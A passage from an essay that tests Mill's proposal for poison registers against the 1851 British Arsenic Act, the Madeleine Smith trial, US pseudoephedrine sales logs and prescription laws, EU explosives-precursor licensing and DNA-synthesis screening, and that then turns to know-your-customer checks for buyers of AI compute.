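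Mill comes nearest to early warning when he remarks that an authority may stop a person who is "evidently preparing to commit a crime". A defender of early warning could build on this, but would have to show that entries in a register can make preparation evident, and they rarely can when almost every buyer is innocent. Suppose again, using the invented figure, that one buyer in 100,000 is a murderer, and that a test for suspicious entries catches every murderer and wrongly flags only 1% of the other buyers. It will flag the murderer and about 1,000 honest people, so any one person flagged has roughly a 0.1% chance of being the murderer, which is too low to make preparation evident.

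Anyone who wants a register to give early warning therefore needs a premise that Mill's passage does not supply. One possible premise is that the entries contain a much better signal than this, for example because the five purchases in a week were very rare among honest buyers. Another is that the response would be so mild, perhaps a polite question, that weak suspicion justifies it. A third is that the possible harm is so great that society should act on a 0.1% chance. This last premise requires the least evidence, but it is also the most dangerous one to give an official who already wants to interfere.

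## The British arsenic register of 1851 and what it achieved

Britain already had a register much like Mill's when *On Liberty* appeared. From June 1851 the law required anyone who sold arsenic to write down who bought it, how much and why. Mill does not mention this law in the poison passage, although he had written to the Home Secretary about it while it was still a bill. The law's history is the nearest thing to a test of his claim that a register can expose poisoners without hindering honest buyers.

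### Arsenic on open sale

Before 1851 almost anyone in Britain could buy or sell arsenic. *A "Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison"* (Bartrip, 1992) describes how ordinary the trade was. Farmers used four pounds of arsenic to dip every hundred sheep, doctors prescribed it for fevers and skin diseases, and manufacturers coloured wallpaper, clothes and toys with it. Dickens's magazine *Household Words* described a little girl asking a village grocer for tea, sugar, red herrings and two ounces of arsenic. *Free Trade in Poisons* (1847), a short notice from the London Medical Gazette, reports that a police superintendent went in disguise to a country shop and paid twopence for enough arsenic to kill almost a hundred people. The shopkeeper weighed it in the scales she used for coffee. She told him she never marked such packets "poison" because she could not write and the word would frighten people.

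Campaigners for legislation regularly quoted a parliamentary return in which coroners in England and Wales listed 540 deaths by poison in 1837 and 1838, 185 of them from arsenic. The true total was probably higher, because the Middlesex coroner sent no return. But most of these deaths were not murders. Courts across the United Kingdom tried 239 people for murder or attempted murder by poison between 1839 and 1849, about 22 a year. Bartrip agrees with other historians that the main danger was accidental poisoning at home and at work.

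Murderers were therefore a tiny share of buyers. Some country druggists estimated that they sold more than a ton of arsenic a year. One ton would supply nearly 18,000 purchases of two ounces each, although farmers bought much larger amounts. Almost every entry in a register of these sales would be for arsenic to treat sheep or seed, or to kill rats.

### The campaign by doctors and pharmacists

The Dorset coroner had argued for a register in the same return. He complained that sellers did not have to record the day, the hour or the buyer, and that justice too often failed as a result. Local Acts for Manchester and Stockport later required a poison book and two witnesses for sales of arsenic and prussic acid. The push for a national law came from the Provincial Medical and Surgical Association, which became the British Medical Association in 1856. In 1849 one of its members, Jonathan Toogood,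 urged the Association to act after a court convicted a woman from Bridgwater of murdering four of her family. It petitioned Parliament to license retailers of arsenic and to require a witness and a written record for every sale.

Bartrip argues that doctors and pharmacists "hijacked" public fear of poisoning for their own purposes. Doctors were losing patients to druggists who prescribed over the counter, and a scandal about careless druggists might bring some patients back. The Pharmaceutical Society, founded in 1841, wanted Parliament to close the trade to unqualified people. Its president, Jacob Bell, thought a law about one poison would be much less useful than a law defining who could call himself a chemist. Without such a definition, any grocer could trade as a "Chemist and Druggist".

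These motives help to explain why the campaigners cared so much about who could sell arsenic, though they do not show that the proposals were bad. The Society sent a questionnaire to 1,600 members and received 993 replies. Of the 761 who said they sold arsenic, almost all claimed that they already asked who the buyer was and what the arsenic was for. Supporters of a total ban on retail sales outnumbered opponents by two to one, perhaps because a ban would have relieved them of an awkward responsibility. The Society's committee rejected a ban as inconsistent with legitimate trade. It concluded that the main danger was sales by unqualified people, who competed with the Society's members.

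### What the Arsenic Act required

The Earl of Carlisle introduced the government's bill in the House of Lords. According to Hansard's report of 13 March 1851, he wanted rules that were easy to carry out and hard to evade, with "no unnecessary obstruction" to people buying arsenic for a legitimate purpose. This is close to the double test that Mill published eight years later. Lord Mountcashell preferred the French rule, under which a buyer needed a medical man's order, and doubted that a register would work as expected. Carlisle did not sound very confident either, and told the Lords that only teaching people "the true spirit of Christianity" could defeat the evil.

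The bill originally required little more than an entry by the seller. After lobbying by the two professional bodies, Carlisle added the buyer's signature, a witness in some cases, and a rule that sellers colour the arsenic so nobody could mistake it for flour. The *Sale of Arsenic Regulation Act 1851* resembles Mill's scheme in most respects.

| | Arsenic Act 1851 | Mill's proposal, 1859 |
|---|---|---|
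| Articles | Colourless preparations of arsenic | Poisons in general |
| Time of sale | Day, month and year | Exact time |
| Buyer | Name, address, occupation and signature | Name and address |
| Purpose | Seller asks and records the answer | Seller asks and records the answer |
| Witness | Only when the seller does not know the buyer | Whenever there is no prescription |
| Warning | Soot or indigo mixed into the arsenic | A label stating the danger |
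| Age | Adults only | No rule |

The Act required the witness to know both the buyer and the seller, which Mill does not. But the Act was easier on most honest customers, because a farmer buying from a druggist who knew him needed no witness. Mill would have required one. The Act set a fine of up to £20 for sellers who broke the rules, buyers who gave false information, and witnesses who vouched for someone they did not know.

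The Act did not apply to arsenic in prescribed medicines or to wholesale orders from retailers. A buyer could get uncoloured arsenic for a non-agricultural purpose if he bought at least ten pounds of it and said that colouring would make it unfit for that purpose. Grocers could keep selling arsenic because the law still did not define a pharmacist. The Act appointed nobody to inspect the books.

Ireland already had an arsenic register sixty years before the 1851 Act. The *Apothecaries' Hall Act, 1791* required buyers of less than a pound of arsenic to sign a book and forbade sales to strangers, with the same £20 penalty as the 1851 Act. Bartrip calls the 1851 Act the first restriction on the sale of poisons in the United Kingdom, but the local Acts he mentions were also earlier. Parliament justified the new law in its preamble by stating that "the unrestricted Sale of Arsenic facilitates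 the Commission of Crime". Mill later warned that officials could say this about almost any freedom.

### Mill's letter to the Home Secretary

On 5 May 1851, Mill wrote to the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, to object to a clause that forbade the sale of less than ten pounds of arsenic to anyone but "a male person of full age". His letter, printed in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XIV*, calls the clause a "gross insult to every woman in the country". Mill wrote that men outnumbered women in the criminal records by four to one, yet Parliament was about to declare Englishwomen poisoners because two or three of the last dozen murders were poisonings by women. He argued that if the latest murderers had been men with red hair, Parliament might as well have disarmed all red-haired men.

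The fear Mill was answering was real enough. The York Historian's *The Victorian "Poison Panic"* (2025) connects it with the trials of three women in Essex between 1846 and 1851. Carlisle, however, had given the Lords a different reason for the clause. In Hansard's report of 24 March 1851, he says that "deplorable accidents" had happened when people sent young children and female servants to buy arsenic. Mill either did not know of this explanation or did not believe it. Such accidents were a poor reason to bar every woman in the country from buying arsenic, but citing them did not accuse women of murder.

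The clause did not become law, but accounts of its removal conflict. Bartrip says that the "indignant remonstrances of ladies" led to its withdrawal, and also that the Commons passed the bill exactly as the Lords had sent it. That would mean the Lords removed it in March. But the Lords passed the bill on the day Carlisle proposed the clause, and six weeks later Mill was still quoting it from the bill before the Commons. The Act refers only to "a Person of full Age". Unless Mill was using an old copy, the Commons must have removed the word "male" after 5 May and before the third reading, which Hansard lists on 23 May without any debate. Mill's letter may have helped, but he noted on his draft that the government had "only officially acknowledged" it, according to the Online Library of Liberty edition.

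In one sentence of the letter, Mill objects to more than the bill's treatment of women. He says that even if all the restrictions applied equally to both sexes, Parliament would still be giving up, to that extent, "one of the most valuable characteristics of English freedom" and treating everyone except the government and its agents as children. But in 1859 he recommended a very similar register and said it involved no infringement of liberty worth taking into account.

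Mill may have changed his mind. By 1859 the register had existed for almost eight years without any obvious loss of English freedom, so he could reasonably have come to view it more favourably. There is no direct evidence that he did, since Mill does not discuss the Act in the poison passage.

He may also have been overstating his case. The letter is a protest on behalf of women, and the remark about English freedom helps him contrast a merely foolish law with an insulting one. He then calls a law applying to both sexes "a specimen of timidity & over caution", which is a fairly mild complaint.

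A third possibility is that Mill was thinking of the ban on small purchases, not the register. The ban was the only restriction left to extend to men, since the rules on entries, witnesses and colouring already applied to both sexes. If Parliament had extended it, no household could have bought a few ounces of arsenic to kill rats, and Mill would have opposed such a ban in 1859 too. This reading fits his next remark, that Parliament would not dare to declare that Englishmen "cannot be trusted with poisons", because those words describe a ban much better than a register. But Parliament could also equalise the rules by deleting "male", as it did, and then his complaint would apply to the Act itself.

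The third reading seems the most likely, though Mill did write "all the restrictions" and passed up an obvious chance to say that he had no objection to the register. It is safest to treat the 1859 argument as his considered view and the letter as a sign that he had once been less comfortable with it.

### Whether arsenic deaths fell

The best evidence that the Act worked comes from Alfred Swaine Taylor, a well-known forensic toxicologist, who testified to a Lords committee in 1857. He thought the Act had done "some good", although he believed that sellers often broke it, and he had never heard of anyone paying a penalty. At least one seller had been penalised, a druggist in Accrington who was fined £5 for selling uncoloured arsenic to a minor.

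Spencer Walpole, then Home Secretary, used Taylor's evidence when he introduced a new poisons bill. The figures in Hansard's report of 8 February 1859 allow a rough comparison of deaths per year.

| Poison | 1837–38 | About twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenic | about 92 | 27 |
| Opium, including laudanum | 98 | 125 |
| Prussic acid | about 14 | 34 |
| All poisons | 270 | 401 |

Recorded arsenic deaths fell by about 70%, but the first column comes from coroners and the second from the Registrar General, and the poison was unspecified in 113 of the later deaths. If arsenic caused 66 or more of those, there was no fall, but that seems unlikely. If arsenic's share of the unspecified deaths was the same as its share of the others, the later figure rises only to about 38, still well below 92.

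Showing that the register caused the fall is much harder. The first figures date from more than a decade before the Act, so the decline may have started before it. Colouring may have prevented accidents on its own. The figures also cover deaths of every kind, and they do not show how many would-be murderers gave up their plans or how many murderers the police caught. Taylor's figures from Guy's Hospital in London are closer in time but too small to settle the question. The hospital had seen two or three arsenic cases annually before the Act, and only two in total in the three years before he testified.

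Meanwhile, total deaths from poison rose. Walpole admitted that the Act had driven people to use other poisons. The rise in deaths from prussic acid fits this, although the later figure includes 15 deaths from oil of bitter almonds, which the earlier one may not include. Carlisle had foreseen the problem in 1851, when he said that the law could keep arsenic from "the ignorant" but could not stop people who knew of other poisons. He refused to list those poisons in the bill for fear of advertising them.

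By the early 1860s Taylor had a much lower opinion of the Act. In a report for the Privy Council he called it "a dead letter, so far as the public safety is concerned". He found that the better druggists no longer sold arsenic by retail, and that the grocers, oilmen and village shopkeepers who did were ignoring the law and selling it uncoloured to anyone with a flimsy excuse. Bartrip concludes that Parliament might as well never have passed the Act.

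That is probably too harsh, because Taylor's two assessments can both be right. In 1857 he was looking mostly at deaths, and later at what happened in shops. If respectable druggists stopped selling arsenic partly to avoid the trouble of registering it, there would have been fewer places to buy it, and deaths could have fallen even though the remaining sellers kept no proper records. But then the Act would have worked by making arsenic harder to get, which is what Mill wanted a register to avoid.

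The Act also did little about trade and industry. In 1857, 340 children at a school in Norwood fell ill after drinking milk diluted with water from a boiler that someone had cleaned with arsenic. The next year in Bradford, a druggist's assistant gave a confectioner arsenic instead of the plaster of Paris he wanted for adulterating his peppermints. About 200 people fell ill and 20 died. A register could not have prevented this, because the assistant did not know he was selling arsenic. Colouring might have, if the law had required druggists to colour the arsenic they kept in store. Walpole wanted rules on how druggists kept poisons as well as how they sold them.

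### The trial of Madeleine Smith

The most famous test of the register in court came in 1857, when prosecutors in Edinburgh charged Madeleine Smith, a young woman from Glasgow, with poisoning her secret lover, Emile L'Angelier. She had agreed to marry another man, and L'Angelier had documents that he said could stop the wedding. *Poisons and Poisoners*, an 1891 article in the medical journal *The Hospital*, recounts that Smith bought arsenic in February and on 6 and 18 March, signing the register each time. She gave rats as an excuse. L'Angelier had a violent attack of sickness on 19 February and died after another on 23 March. The authorities exhumed his body and found plenty of arsenic in it.

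The entries proved that Smith had obtained arsenic, most recently only five days before the death. The Quack Doctor's *Dr MacKenzie's Harmless Arsenic Complexion Wafers* notes her defence that she had wanted it as a cosmetic. By her own account, then, the purpose recorded in the register was false, and giving the druggist false information was an offence under the Act.

But the prosecution could not prove that she had given L'Angelier the poison. She had asked him to come on 21 March, and her letter reached him a day late. On the evening of the 22nd he went out, and nobody could say where. He came home at two in the morning in agony. No witness had seen them together that night, and Smith said she had not met him for three weeks. The jury returned the Scottish verdict of "not proven", and she went free.

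The dates in the register also helped the defence. According to Crime Library's *The Madeleine Smith Story*, her counsel pointed out that L'Angelier's first attack came two days before her first recorded purchase. If the books were complete, she could not have caused that illness with arsenic bought over the counter, and someone else might have been poisoning him, or he might have been taking it himself. A good register can thus protect an innocent suspect, but if grocers were selling arsenic without recording it, as Taylor believed, a missing entry meant little.

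The case provides hardly any evidence about deterrence. Signing her own name in the register did not stop Smith if she was guilty, and it helped to put her on trial for her life if she was innocent. *Poisons and Poisoners* concluded that a signature might occasionally help to trace a criminal but was "a very poor protection to the destined victim", and called for poison to be sold only on prescription, a rule Mill had rejected. The article also suggested that dread of detection kept many people from trying murder, so even this critic thought that evidence was worth having.

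In 1859 Walpole claimed only that his new bill might "occasionally facilitate detection and promote evidence" in murder cases, as he told the Commons. Mill made a stronger claim the same year, predicting that a register would be a "very considerable" obstacle to anyone who hoped to escape detection. Judging by the Smith trial, Walpole was closer to the truth.

### From registering buyers to licensing sellers

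A bill of 1858 would have licensed new poison sellers after an examination, as Hansard's report of 4 June 1858 shows, but the Pharmaceutical Society opposed further poison laws unless Parliament also regulated the profession. The Pharmacy Act 1868 regulated both poisons and pharmacists. It covered 15 named poisons, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Anniversary of the Pharmacy Act*, and allowed only qualified pharmacists to sell them. The arsenic register stayed in force alongside it.

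Under the 1851 Act, nobody had much reason to report a careless grocer, since his customers liked the convenience and the police had other work. After 1868, he was taking trade from people who had studied and paid for the right to sell poisons. Bartrip explains that the Society prosecuted unqualified sellers to protect its members' business. Professional self-interest, which had done much to shape the campaign, therefore led to some of the enforcement that the register had lacked.

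The remedy was imperfect. A society of pharmacists had an obvious motive to prosecute a grocer, but much less motive to check whether its own members wrote down false names. The *Sanitary Record* was still complaining of "free trade in arsenic" in 1879. The new rule also burdened buyers, since a gardener who had once bought weedkiller from the ironmonger might now have to travel to find a chemist.

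By 1903 a government committee had concluded that farmers and gardeners were suffering inconvenience. *The Report of the Parliamentary Committee on Poisons* (1903), another article in *The Hospital*, reports that the committee heard 26 witnesses and recommended licensing other shopkeepers to sell poisons for farms and gardens. One member dissented because he was not convinced that honest users had met serious practical difficulty. *The Hospital* agreed with him and called the report "most disappointing", though a medical journal may not have been well placed to judge what was convenient for farmers. Parliament sided with the majority in the Poisons and Pharmacy Act 1908 (Irish Statute Book), which let local authorities license other sellers of products such as sheep dip and weedkiller but still required those sellers to follow the Arsenic Act.

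This is useful evidence for the first half of Mill's prediction, that a register would be no material impediment to lawful buyers. In 1908 Parliament responded to complaints about a shortage of sellers by relaxing the limits on who could sell, but it kept the register, which suggests that few people found signing the book a serious nuisance. The evidence is weaker because sellers did not always obey the law, and many buyers in the 1850s and 1860s never had to sign anything. But the careful druggists in the Society's survey had been asking buyers for their names and purposes before the law required it, apparently without driving them away.

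The second half of Mill's claim, that the register would make it very hard to misuse poison without detection, has much weaker support. Arsenic deaths probably fell, but nobody can now separate the reasons, and the one famous prosecution ended without a conviction. Still, village shops ignored the register, so it was not a fair test of Mill's scheme. A defender can reasonably say that the scheme might have done better if somebody had enforced it.

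Enforcement would have imposed its own burdens, however. Walpole's bill of 1859 would have allowed justices to send a constable into any shop that kept poisons to check that it was obeying the law. Mill's passage doesn't provide for such visits, and he counts only the burden on the buyer. To make the register work in every village, the state would have needed either officials who could enter shops and read the books, or fewer sellers, with something to lose if they broke the law. Farmers and gardeners complained about limiting the number of sellers.

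## Registers and licences for drug precursors, explosives and synthetic DNA

Sellers did not reliably keep the arsenic register, so it was a poor test of what a register can do. A better test has since come from American pharmacies, which record sales of a cold medicine. Two states went further and required every buyer to have a prescription, a rule Mill rejected for poisons.

### Logging buyers of cold medicine

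Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant and the main ingredient of home-made methamphetamine. In *Drug Control* (2013), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared states' attempts to control it. GAO found that American police reported more than 24,000 "lab incidents" in 2004, meaning discoveries of laboratories, dump sites, chemicals or glassware. Most of the labs were small, but they could catch fire and expose children to toxic chemicals.

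Congress responded with the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which requires sellers to keep the medicine behind the counter, check identification, limit how much each customer buys per day and per month, and record every sale in a log. The log is milder than Mill's register in that the buyer needs no witness and gives no reason. The quantity limits go beyond Mill's register, because a seller must refuse a customer who has reached them.

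With paper logs, officers had to go from shop to shop for leads. Many states therefore joined the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), an electronic log that the medicine's manufacturers pay for. GAO reports that between January and July 2012, pharmacies in 17 states made about 18.7 million sales through NPLEx, and that it blocked another 500,000, or 2.6% of attempted sales. It can also block sales to people convicted of making methamphetamine, the kind of restriction Mill allowed for proven offenders.

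In the three states that had used electronic logs longest, home laboratory incidents fell after the sales restrictions of 2004 to 2006 but then rose steeply.

| State | Electronic log began | Incidents in 2004 | In 2007 | In 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |

GAO gives two main reasons. Producers had found a simpler way to make small batches, and they had learned to recruit other people to buy the medicine for them ("smurfing"). Each recruit stays within the legal limit, so the log shows only ordinary purchases. The recruits included students, elderly people and homeless people, and a box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100. In Tennessee, a group of at least eight people used more than 70 false identities over nine months, and the log blocked just one of their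 purchases.

The figures don't prove that the logs had no effect. Incidents might have risen even faster without them, and since the police can only count the labs they find, a log that helped them find more would raise the count. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, describe a similar puzzle in Queensland, where the number of labs detected rose significantly once 90% of pharmacies had joined an electronic sales record. Still, the American log seems unlikely to have been the "very considerable" obstacle Mill expected a register to be. Mill had in mind one buyer and one poisoning. A methamphetamine producer needs a steady supply, which ought to be easier to notice, but can spread the purchases among many people who each claim to need cold medicine.

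The log was more useful as evidence. An official in Iowa told GAO that once the police had a suspect, the records helped them estimate how much medicine the suspect had diverted and decide which shops to ask for video of the buyer. In Tennessee, a task force set up an email alert for one suspect's purchases. After an alert came in, investigators found that the suspect had sold the medicine to a producer in Mississippi. But false identities were making the records less reliable, and some prosecutors had come to prefer eyewitnesses.

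Officials in Indiana and Tennessee said that people attempting to buy more than the limit became harder to identify after the states switched to a system that blocked such sales. The older systems had recorded these purchases without stopping them, and each was an offence that could justify a search warrant. Blocking a suspicious sale can therefore deprive the police of evidence that a register is meant to collect.

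### What prescriptions added

Oregon required a prescription for pseudoephedrine from July 2006 and Mississippi from July 2010. Methamphetamine lab incidents then fell in both states, in Mississippi by 66% from their peak to about 321 in 2011. But they also fell in neighbouring states that had no such rule. Between 2005 and 2011 they fell by 76% in California and 94% in Washington, and between 2009 and 2011 they fell by more than half in every state bordering Mississippi except Tennessee. Part of the fall in 2011 may reflect less reporting, because federal money for cleaning up labs, which gave local police a reason to report them, ran out for much of that year.

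GAO therefore built a statistical model for Oregon that compared changes over time:

effect of the rule = (Oregon after − Oregon before) − (other states after − other states before).

The second bracket removes changes that occurred everywhere. The model also adjusted for policing, drug arrests, distance from Mexico and several other factors, and estimated that the prescription rule cut Oregon's rate of lab incidents by more than 90%.

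Oregon's incidents had already dropped by nearly 63% from their 2004 peak before the prescription rule began, so there were few labs left for it to remove. An earlier study that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed found no effect from the rule and attributed this to the low starting number. GAO checked its own result with a second method, which confirmed the direction of the effect but could not determine its size.

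Mississippi is a better test because it still had many small labs when its rule began. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*, compared it with a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted mixture of other states chosen to match its earlier record. Over two years the police seized 766 small labs in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 in the synthetic state. They repeated the comparison for each of the other states as if it had passed the law, and none showed so large a drop.

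Kentucky and Tennessee made up about half of the synthetic state, and both had electronic logs, so the study comes fairly close to comparing a prescription rule with a register. The prescription rule did much better at reducing small labs. But more than a quarter of the synthetic state was the District of Columbia, which is an odd match for a largely rural state, and the police may have looked less hard for labs once the law was in force.

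The same study found no effect on the price of methamphetamine. Scarcity should have raised the price, so users could probably get the drug as easily as before. Roughly 80% of the American supply came from Mexico, and the small labs that the law closed produced at most 200 doses a batch. Giommoni and colleagues cite research estimating that American controls on the ingredients more than doubled the cost of domestic production, but that extra imports from Mexico offset most of the effect on prices.

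People also crossed state lines to buy the medicine. GAO found that people with Mississippi identification had made more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states since those states joined the electronic log, though some of these buyers were surely just treating colds. Arkansas and Alabama responded by placing restrictions on out-of-state buyers, in effect applying Mississippi's rule in their own pharmacies.

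### The cost to patients

Mill objected to such a rule because it burdened lawful buyers. In Mississippi, combined sales and prescriptions of pseudoephedrine fell from about 749,000 packages in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. GAO could not say how many of the missing packages would have gone to people with colds. Sales of phenylephrine, the main alternative, did not rise. Many of the lost customers may have been buying for drug producers, or patients may have thought phenylephrine was useless and gone without. Pharmacy officials and patient groups in both states had heard few complaints, but nobody had surveyed patients about the rule.

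Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham (2015), in *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, estimated how much cheaper a box of cold medicine would have to be for people to accept each restriction on buying it. They asked about 2,000 people online to choose repeatedly between medicines that differed in price and restrictions.

| Restriction | Discount needed per box |
|---|---|
| Showing identification | No significant amount |
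| Asking for the medicine at the counter | $9.68 |
| Getting a prescription | $14.17, on top of the doctor's charge |

These amounts look too high for a medicine that could cost $7 a box, and people may object to a restriction more in a survey than they would in a shop. The participants also seemed to like limits on how much they could buy, which is strange. The ranking of the restrictions is more believable than the amounts, and it supports half of Mill's argument. Giving a name hardly bothered anyone, while having to see a doctor was a real burden.

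On a very rough estimate, the costs and benefits of Mississippi's prescription rule were similar. Replacing a counter sale with a prescription cost patients another $4.49 a box. On 749,000 packages a year that is about $3.4 million, or some $2,550 for each small lab the law prevented. Cunningham and colleagues cite a national cost of $61 million in 2005 for cleaning up labs and for the injuries and deaths they caused. Divided by the record 24,000 incidents of the year before, that is about $2,540 per incident. The estimate leaves out doctors' charges and the benefit to children who no longer lived beside a lab. It is too crude to show that either rule was better, but it suggests that Mill was wrong if he thought a medical certificate could never be worth its cost.

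In 2021 both states dropped the prescription rule, which still burdened patients but no longer prevented much. The Portland television station KOIN reported that Oregon's Senate passed the repeal 27 to 2 and that Mississippi's legislature had just repealed its own law. By then, production had moved from home labs to Mexico, according to the Hermiston Herald's *Bill erasing requirement for pseudoephedrine prescription passes House*. Our Tupelo's *Mississippi lawmakers allow for purchase of Sudafed, Claritin-D without prescription* adds that producers had found cheaper ingredients.

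Oregon and Mississippi both went back to a register. Oregon's pharmacists must record each sale electronically and keep to a quantity limit. Mississippi Board of Pharmacy (2023) rules allow a buyer 3.6 grams a day and 7.2 grams in thirty days, and give police real-time access to the log. Strict rules are often hard to repeal, so it is encouraging that both legislatures relaxed theirs when the reason for them had weakened.

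### Licences for explosives and poisons

With explosives, governments moved in the opposite direction. Some household chemicals, such as strong hydrogen peroxide, a bleach, can also go into a home-made bomb. The European Commission proposed common rules for these "explosives precursors" in 2010, and the European Union adopted the rules in January 2013. The rules restricted sales to the general public but let each member state make exceptions through licences or registration, so a government could choose a scheme quite like Mill's.

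The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced those rules and dropped the registration option. A state may still license private buyers of certain substances, but can no longer let them buy simply by signing for the purchase. The preamble gives as reasons that different national systems obstructed trade and that the existing controls had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring" the chemicals. The European Commission had already asked governments in 2017 to reassess their systems, and it complained in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) that the differences between them left "important security gaps".

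Neither reason shows that registration worked worse than licensing. The complaint about criminals applies to both systems, and a single European register would have removed the differences between countries just as well as a single licence. The security gaps are a stronger point, because a bomb-maker who cannot get a licence at home could drive to a country that requires only a name, much as people from Mississippi drove to Alabama. But the gaps too are a reason to have the same rule everywhere, whether that is registration or licensing.

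A better case for licences is that a register may fail to deter some bombers or expose them in time. A suicide bomber, like a poisoner who means to die with the victim, has no punishment to fear. A bomb-maker may also need only one purchase, leaving the police no pattern to notice. In that case, the seller has to be able to refuse the sale or raise the alarm at once. The 2019 regulation also tries to provide for this by requiring businesses to report suspicious transactions.

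Britain chose licences while it was still a member of the EU. The Deregulation Act 2015 rewrote the Poisons Act 1972 so that a member of the public needs a Home Office licence to acquire, possess or use the listed explosives precursors and poisons. Before that, a private buyer of a listed poison usually signed the seller's register. Arsenic is on the list, so Britain has replaced registration with licensing for the poison that the 1851 Act covered.

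These laws also reverse Mill's priorities by restricting private buyers while largely letting businesses keep buying. This makes practical sense, because a firm that orders the same chemical every month has premises, accounts and something to lose. But an amateur chemist, who may be just as harmless, must persuade an official to allow the purchase.

### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to order. This DNA is useful in ordinary research, but it could also help someone recreate a dangerous virus. A careful supplier therefore compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and verifies who the customer is.

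A DNA supplier can check both the order and the customer. Mill's druggist could check only the customer, because arsenic for rats is identical to arsenic for murder. A DNA order specifies what the customer wants to make, and most orders resemble nothing dangerous, so the supplier can send them without asking many questions. A match to a dangerous sequence doesn't prove bad intent, since a vaccine researcher may need the same sequence as an attacker, but the supplier can use it to decide which customers to look at closely. Very few lawful buyers then have to explain themselves, and those who do are mostly specialists who can show where they work.

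For years this screening was voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the United States issued a policy that makes it a condition of federal research funding, according to a Chinese news report that draws on the journal *Science* (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, which have to verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days.

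Biosecurity experts quoted by 王 welcomed the change but pointed to several gaps. The policy does not apply abroad, to machines already in use or to other ways of altering a pathogen, and some of its technical wording is vague. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must do much of the work of implementing it, with no guarantee of enough money. The policy also excludes researchers without federal funding, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to include them.

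British guidance published in 2024 asks suppliers to screen customers and orders but does not require it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening to other countries without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories. She also notes that the industry supports compulsory screening. That is understandable, since a company that screens voluntarily pays for the checks and may lose customers to one that doesn't. British pharmacists had a similar interest in stopping grocers who sold arsenic without recording it.

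A supplier is supposed to refuse an order for a dangerous sequence if the customer does not convince it that the order is legitimate. For those few orders, the supplier does much more than record a name. It decides who may have the article, so it is issuing or withholding a licence, even though no official is involved. Mill might have accepted some refusals, since ordering the parts of a deadly virus without being able to explain why comes closer to evident preparation for a crime than asking for rat poison does. But the supplier will usually be acting on suspicion, and Mill required more than that.

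How well suppliers screen matters more than how many of them have a screening policy. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 proposed by Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security. Under these goals, more than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Lawful customers would still be able to buy cheaply and with little trouble. These goals are not evidence of how well screening works now.

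Another goal is to keep would-be attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through. Mill's register needs no such secrecy, since it deters only people who know about it. Screening is meant to catch the order itself, so knowing about it could help an attacker avoid it.

### Where registers held and where they gave way

Cold medicine probably kept its register, rather than moving to prescription, mainly because it has so many lawful buyers. Finlay and colleagues estimated that Americans bought about 57 million boxes a year for legitimate use, and that a national prescription rule would cost these buyers $810 million annually. Hardly any private person needs concentrated explosives precursors or arsenic, so licensing them burdens only a few people, who have little political influence. This helps explain the laws but is a weaker justification for them, since a licence is just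 as much of a nuisance to the person who needs one when few others do.

Substitutes can weaken the case for both sales logs and prescription rules. Once imports had replaced home-made methamphetamine, neither rule could do much about the supply, so it made sense to keep the less burdensome one. The 1851 Act had the same weakness, since arsenic buyers turned to other poisons. Lawful users also need substitutes. If phenylephrine had worked as well as pseudoephedrine, a prescription rule would have burdened patients much less.

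The scale of the harm matters because a register works only if society can withstand the first offence. The police can close a home lab and then prosecute its suppliers, but where one offence could kill dozens of people or far more, governments have wanted someone to be able to refuse the buyer. They have not shown with data that licences or screening prevent more attacks than registration would, and such attacks are so rare that doing so would be very difficult.

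Evidence from drug laws supports registers most strongly on traceability. Giommoni and colleagues examined 37 measures and found a measurable effect for 5 of the 10 aimed at wholesalers, compared with 7 of the 25 aimed at shops. One of the most successful measures was a 1989 American law that required wholesalers to record their sales of certain chemicals and let the police examine the records. Afterwards the price of heroin rose by 93% and that of cocaine by 36%, and hospital admissions for methamphetamine in California fell by 35%. The effects lasted between one and five years, until traffickers found other methods or suppliers.

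The studies measure the effect of each law as a whole, so record-keeping may not explain all of it. The result is still plausible, because a trafficker who needs chemicals by the barrel must buy from one of a few large sellers, who can easily notice an unusual order. An order that size is also hard to disguise as a few hundred ordinary purchases of cold medicine.

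## Identity checks on buyers of compute and users of powerful models

A developer who rents compute for one of the largest AI models has only a few sellers to choose from, as does a trafficker who needs chemicals by the barrel. A record of these rentals should therefore be more useful than a log of cold medicine sales.

### How Egan and Heim's scheme would work

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed such a record for the United States in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They borrowed the idea from American banking law, which requires banks to verify their customers, find out who really owns a company that opens an account, and report suspicious activity.

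1. The government sets a threshold in FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached by 2023, and reviewing it regularly.
2. The compute provider, usually a cloud company, tracks each customer's chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, and providers already count them in order to send bills.
3. A customer whose order exceeds the threshold, or whose use approaches it, has to pass an identity check. The provider could set itself warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold.
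4. The provider records who the customer is, who owns it and broadly what it wants the compute for, and checks the answers against official registries.
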